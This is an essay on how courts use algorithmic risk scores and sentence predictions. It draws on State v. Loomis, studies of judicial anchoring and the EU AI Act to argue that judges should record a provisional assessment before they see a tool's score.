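Vincent Chiao wants to reduce the differences between judges. In Nebraska, for example, one judge gave drug offenders prison terms twice as long as a colleague did in similar cases. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) describes how Chiao's system would work. The court collects a large number of past sentences. A judge with a new case enters the relevant facts, and the program predicts a sentence from what judges have done in similar cases, which Chiao calls "a particularized snapshot of the central tendency".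 She decides after seeing the prediction. It doesn't bind her, she has to give reasons, and Chiao would encourage her to set it aside in a highly unusual case. Her sentence is then added to the data for later predictions.

A small change would turn this into a double check. The judge already has to enter the facts before the prediction appears, so the form could ask for her intended sentence at the same time. She would then have to consider whether the case was unusual before the program showed her the usual sentence. Brodowski (2024), in *Datengestützte Prognose justizieller Entscheidungen*, points out that systems for predicting court decisions cannot recognise when a new case differs from earlier ones in a legally important way.

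The provisional sentences would also be better data than the final ones. Suppose the program predicts 24 months for a certain burglary, but judges have come to think that 18 months is enough. If they see the prediction and move halfway towards it, they impose 21 months, and that figure enters the program's data as the sentence judges favour. A court that had stored the provisional sentences would know that judges favour 18. This is one way prediction systems could petrify the law, as Brodowski warns they can.

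Ryberg's own objection to Chiao applies whether the judge sees the prediction before or after making an assessment. Suppose three judges would give the same burglar 12, 24 and 36 months. The program predicts 24, and each judge moves halfway towards it, so the sentences become 18, 24 and 30. If 24 months is the just sentence, the average error falls from eight months to four. But if the just sentence is 12 months, the average error is still 12 months, because the harshest judge's sentence falls by six months and the most lenient judge's rises by six. Ryberg notes that many theorists of punishment consider actual sentences much too severe. He also raises the reply that an extra day in prison is worse the more excessive the sentence already is. On that view, the narrower spread is still an improvement.

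The other writer, Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, worries more about anchoring and distinguishes two kinds. Starting-point anchoring is the pull of an initial number, such as the bottom of a Guidelines range. In what he calls philosophy anchoring, a score draws the judge's attention to one purpose of punishment at the expense of the others. COMPAS, for instance, gives the judge three bar charts with scores from one to ten, all about the danger of future crime. The charts don't cover what the offender deserves or whether treatment would help him, and the judge may give those questions less weight because they have no scores.

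A provisional assessment could protect against both, but not if the judge has to fill in only the chance of reoffending, because she would then be focusing on risk before seeing any score. At sentencing she should therefore write down her intended sentence and her reasons first, and then her estimate of risk.

Donohue does not propose such a step. He imagines an AI assistant that would point out unusual features of a case "while the judge is making the sentencing decision". It would also tell her when she was departing from her own past practice, and could note where she regularly departed from her colleagues'. These comparisons, like the Chinese deviation warnings, need a draft sentence to check, so they could work as a double check. The assistant could point out unusual features at any time, and doing so early might help the judge by adding facts without suggesting an answer.

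Donohue also points out that sentencing judges often know the risk score from earlier stages of the case, which no form can prevent. Sealing the score at sentencing achieves little if the same judge already read it at the bail hearing.

### *State v. Loomis*: limits on use, but no sequence

Eric Loomis's case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included his COMPAS scores, and the trial judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, the scores described groups rather than him individually, and the tool took his sex into account.

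The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments in 2016, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis* (2017). The court reasoned that Loomis could have checked the facts that went into the scores, since they came from public records and from him. It found the sentence individual enough because the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the tool. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge had actually considered his sex.

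The court did bar judges from using a score "to determine whether an offender is incarcerated" or "to determine the severity of the sentence". A judge must also explain which other factors support the sentence. The presentence report must carry five warnings: that the method is a trade secret; that the scores rely on group data and can't identify specific high-risk individuals; that nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin; that studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk; and that its makers developed it for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing.

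None of this determines when the judge reads the score. The scores in Loomis's case were part of the presentence report, so a judge could see them before forming a view. But a Wisconsin court could put them in a sealed appendix, with the warnings on its first page, and still comply with the ruling.

The judge-first order would also make the ruling easier to enforce. If a judge writes "five years" before opening the appendix and then gives a man six, the file shows that she added a year. She might have a good reason, such as a conviction she had overlooked. If she has none, the man can argue on appeal that the scores determined the severity of his sentence, and he has better evidence for this than a defendant usually does.

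Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, stressed that the court had allowed judges to consider the scores but not to rely on them. That distinction is almost impossible to apply in a single case. It is easier to apply over a hundred cases in which the judge made a provisional assessment before seeing the score. A judge who looks at every score and changes her sentence in a few cases, for reasons in the file, is considering the scores. If she changes it whenever the score differs from her assessment, she is relying on them.

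If a score may not affect whether someone goes to prison or for how long, it is unclear what a judge using it as a double check may do when it disagrees with her own assessment. The ruling did allow judges to use scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone could live safely under supervision, and set the terms of probation. So a judge who had written "18 months in prison" could apparently consider treatment instead because of a low score, but couldn't raise the sentence to 24 months because of a high one. This is close to the rule that allows changes only towards leniency. But diversion also affects whether someone goes to prison, and the court did not fully reconcile the two parts of its ruling.

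### Warnings as the alternative to reordering

The Wisconsin court relied on warnings to make judges sceptical, whereas the double check relies on timing. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *State v. Loomis* argues that the warnings are unlikely to work, because they urge caution without indicating how much to discount the score. The warning about minority offenders, for instance, refers to "questions", while ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. (Other researchers disputed what that showed about bias.) The comment adds that a judge may anchor on a score without noticing, in which case knowing the tool's weaknesses may not help her.

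In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača, who both worked on the Broward County experiment, tested the Wisconsin warnings. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no difference, and neither did telling people that the program was not very accurate.

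In the main design, participants first decided without seeing the program's prediction. Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tested the warnings on people who saw the prediction from the start, and again found no effect on bail decisions. So people sticking to their first answer does not fully explain why the warnings had no effect. Combining striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers did make participants follow the advice less, but they resisted it more when it was closer to the truth.

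These participants were not judges, and a judge who has attended a seminar on COMPAS might make better use of a warning. Still, the experiment gives a court little reason to choose warnings over reordering. The warnings did not change the bail decisions, whereas changing the order had a large effect on people's first judgements in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, though it did not reliably improve their final decisions. A court could easily use both, but it might do better to replace a general caution with a specific one next to the score, such as "this tool does not take into account whether the defendant has a place to stay".

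### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates these tools according to how risky each use is. Karayigit and Çelikkaya, in *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice*, describe its strategy as human-centric, emphasizing a balance between technological progress and fundamental rights. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses and, for a longer list of high-risk uses, imposes duties on the companies that supply the systems and the authorities that use them.

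Some risk assessment tools may fall outside the Act. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, researchers chose the form of the older formulas themselves instead of letting a program learn it from data. A lawyer could argue that adding up nine weighted answers is not AI, and the opposing lawyer could reply that a computer fitted the weights to data. The outcome may differ from tool to tool.

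If the Act applies, Article 5 may ban the tool. It bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of their personality. The ban depends on what the prediction is based on, so showing the prediction to the judge only after the judge's own assessment would not make a banned tool lawful.

A tool that is not banned will usually be on the high-risk list. The list includes systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending. The Act defines those authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, such as Catalonia's prison service. The list also includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and apply the law to them, which probably covers a score that a bail judge uses to assess a defendant.

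Article 6(3) contains an exception that seems at first sight to cover the double check. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions, and meets one of four conditions. One is that the system is meant to improve the result of a human activity that someone has already completed. Another is that it is meant to detect departures from earlier decision patterns, and not to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. A supplier could argue that a judge who has recorded "20%, release" has completed her assessment, and that the score only helps her improve it.

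The argument fails for a recidivism score because, under the last sentence of the same paragraph, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A score that uses a person's age and record to predict whether they will commit another crime does this, even if the judge sees it only after making their own assessment.

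Even without the profiling rule, the exemption would be a poor fit. The preamble's example of improving completed work is software that improves the wording of a finished document. A provisional assessment is unfinished, since the judge records it in order to reconsider it. A double check that never materially influenced a decision would also not be worth the clerk's time.

The exemption may apply to software that compares a draft sentence with past ones, because the software predicts what courts do, not what the defendant will do. The preamble gives a similar example, a program that checks a teacher's marks for departures from his usual pattern. But the definition of profiling also covers the analysis of a person's performance at work. Under a literal reading, a program that tracks how one judge's sentences differ from her colleagues', as Donohue's assistant might, profiles the judge. The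 teacher example suggests that the legislators didn't intend such a strict reading, but the text alone doesn't settle the question.

For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

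Making users aware of a bias is a modest goal, which a supplier could try to meet with a training session and a line of text on the screen. The experiment on the Wisconsin warnings suggests that this might not change anybody's decision. The supplier could also hide the score until the judge has entered her own estimate and present that as an oversight measure, which Article 14 permits but does not require. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. In general, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The legislators were thus willing to prescribe a checking procedure, but they did not prescribe one for risk scores.

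The EU AI Act's duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A court therefore has time to design its own rule on when a tool may enter a case. The ban in Article 5 of the Act has applied since February 2025.

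### When the defence sees the score

A defendant can't answer a score that he hasn't seen. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on confidential information that the defence had never received. In *Garcia Alva v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a detained man's lawyer could not see the parts of the file that mattered most for challenging his detention. Neither case involved an algorithm, but the same objection would apply to a judge who opens a score after the hearing and then raises bail in her chambers. Donohue acknowledges that people might see his own assistant as an improper private communication with the judge.

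The double check makes it harder to decide when to disclose the score to the parties. A prosecutor who has it before the hearing can leak it to the judge before the judge's own assessment, but a defence lawyer who receives it only with the final decision can no longer object.

Before the hearing, the court can give both sides the facts entered into the tool, such as "two missed court dates", but withhold the score. The defence can then check the facts and may find, for example, that one of those dates belongs to another man. The judge hears the case and records her provisional assessment, and the clerk then gives the score to her and both lawyers at the same time. Each lawyer has a minute to comment before she decides. If the tool's formula is public, like that of the Public Safety Assessment, the lawyers can work out the score in advance, so the court would also have to forbid them to mention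 it until she has recorded her assessment.

That extra minute matters even when the judge and the tool agree. If both have counted the other man's missed court date against the defendant, the defence lawyer may be the only person in the room who can point out the mistake.

Secret formulas are a greater problem. The Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis could check the facts about himself, but a defendant can't argue that the tool gives his age too much weight without seeing the formula. Having the judge make her own assessment first doesn't solve this, but it does narrow the dispute, because he has less reason to care how the formula works if she keeps her provisional assessment after seeing the score.

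### Whether an early record is prejudgement

A defendant who learns that the judge wrote "detain" before the end of the case may think she had already made up her mind. European law treats early views as a matter of degree. In *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that making detention decisions before the trial does not by itself make a trial judge partial. The court still found a violation because the judge had repeatedly kept the defendant in custody under a provision that required a particularly strong suspicion of guilt, which was too close to the question he had to decide at trial.

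A provisional assessment in a bail case should therefore address the chance that the defendant will miss court, not whether he committed the burglary. The form can make clear that the assessment is provisional by calling it an "estimate before the score, open to change" instead of a "decision", which matters particularly if the defendant sees it in his file a year later.

The timing of the judge's written assessment matters more than the wording. If she writes it before the hearing, as in Bennett's procedure, the defence can complain that she took a position before listening to anyone. If she writes it after the sister has offered the room and both lawyers have spoken, she has heard everything except the score, and recording her view is hard to distinguish from ordinary judging. By then, however, the prosecutor's request for bail may have anchored her. If the court also asks her for an earlier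 estimate from the file alone, that estimate should stay a private note, and only the later one should count for the disagreement rule.

It is less certain whether the defendant may see the provisional assessment. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that nobody may question a judge about the thinking behind her decision. Judges could invoke the same principle to keep their first estimates private. But an assessment that the procedure requires, on a time-stamped official form, differs from a judge's private note. Statisticians could still study the records if the court kept them secret from defendants, but the assessment would lose much of its value because a defendant whom the judge first wanted to release would never find out.

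A reasonable compromise would give the defence the judge's provisional assessment whenever the final decision is harsher. In those cases the score may have led to the defendant losing his liberty, and he needs the record as evidence of that. The argument for disclosure is weaker where the judge became more lenient, although prosecutors would no doubt want the same right.

### Whether the judge must explain a change

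Courts generally explain the decision they reached, not how their view developed. Donohue notes that American federal judges need not explain their sentences in depth, as long as they indicate that they considered the relevant factors. He uses this to answer critics of secret algorithms, arguing that a judge can be nearly as opaque. In Wisconsin, *Loomis* requires judges to name factors other than the score, but it does not require them to compare the sentence with an earlier draft.

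Written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced a judge. Brodowski calls it naive to assume that judges first set down the facts and only then turn to the law, because they write each part with the other in view. A judge who detains a man after seeing his score can likewise write as though his missed court dates had already decided the matter. Brodowski also warns that a court decision isn't shown to be sound or wrong by whether it matches the predicted one. For the same reason, a judge can't justify changing her mind by saying only that she has moved closer to the score.

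German writing comes closer to requiring an explanation. *Ibrahim Yanik* (Schiemann, 2026) reviews Yanik's doctoral thesis on algorithms in sentencing. Yanik concludes that a system whose sentence binds the judge would violate the German constitution, but that one which only supports her is lawful under two conditions. The court must take precautions so that the system's suggestion does not bind her in practice, and the defendant must be able to follow how the judge and the system together arrived at the sentence. As Schiemann reports them, these conditions don't require the judge to choose a sentence before seeing the system's suggestion. But a defendant would probably struggle to follow how the two arrived at the sentence from the final reasons alone, and could see it directly if he were given the judge's first sentence, the system's suggestion and an explanation of any change.

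The AI Act also supports having judges make their own assessment before seeing the score. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A judge who saw the score first can say only that she took it into account, whereas one who had already recorded "20%, release" can explain that the score led her to reread the record and that she set bail because she found a second missed court date there.

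In France, such an explanation could decide whether the order is lawful. Under French data-protection law, a court decision that assesses a person's behaviour cannot be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of his personality. A judge who changes "release" to "detain" and gives the score as her only reason appears to breach this rule. If she gives the missed date as her reason, she can argue that she based the decision on the record and used the score only to decide where to look. Some judges would learn to phrase every change that way, so an appeal court would have to check whether the judge had really overlooked the date in her first assessment.

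Yanik's more realistic uses for algorithms in German courts include the penal order, a written procedure for minor offences, usually without a hearing. Schiemann also sees potential in such simple, standardised cases. But the judge in a penal order starts with the prosecutor's application, which already names the penalty. The court would therefore have to withhold both the algorithm's suggestion and the requested penalty until she had read the facts and made her own assessment.
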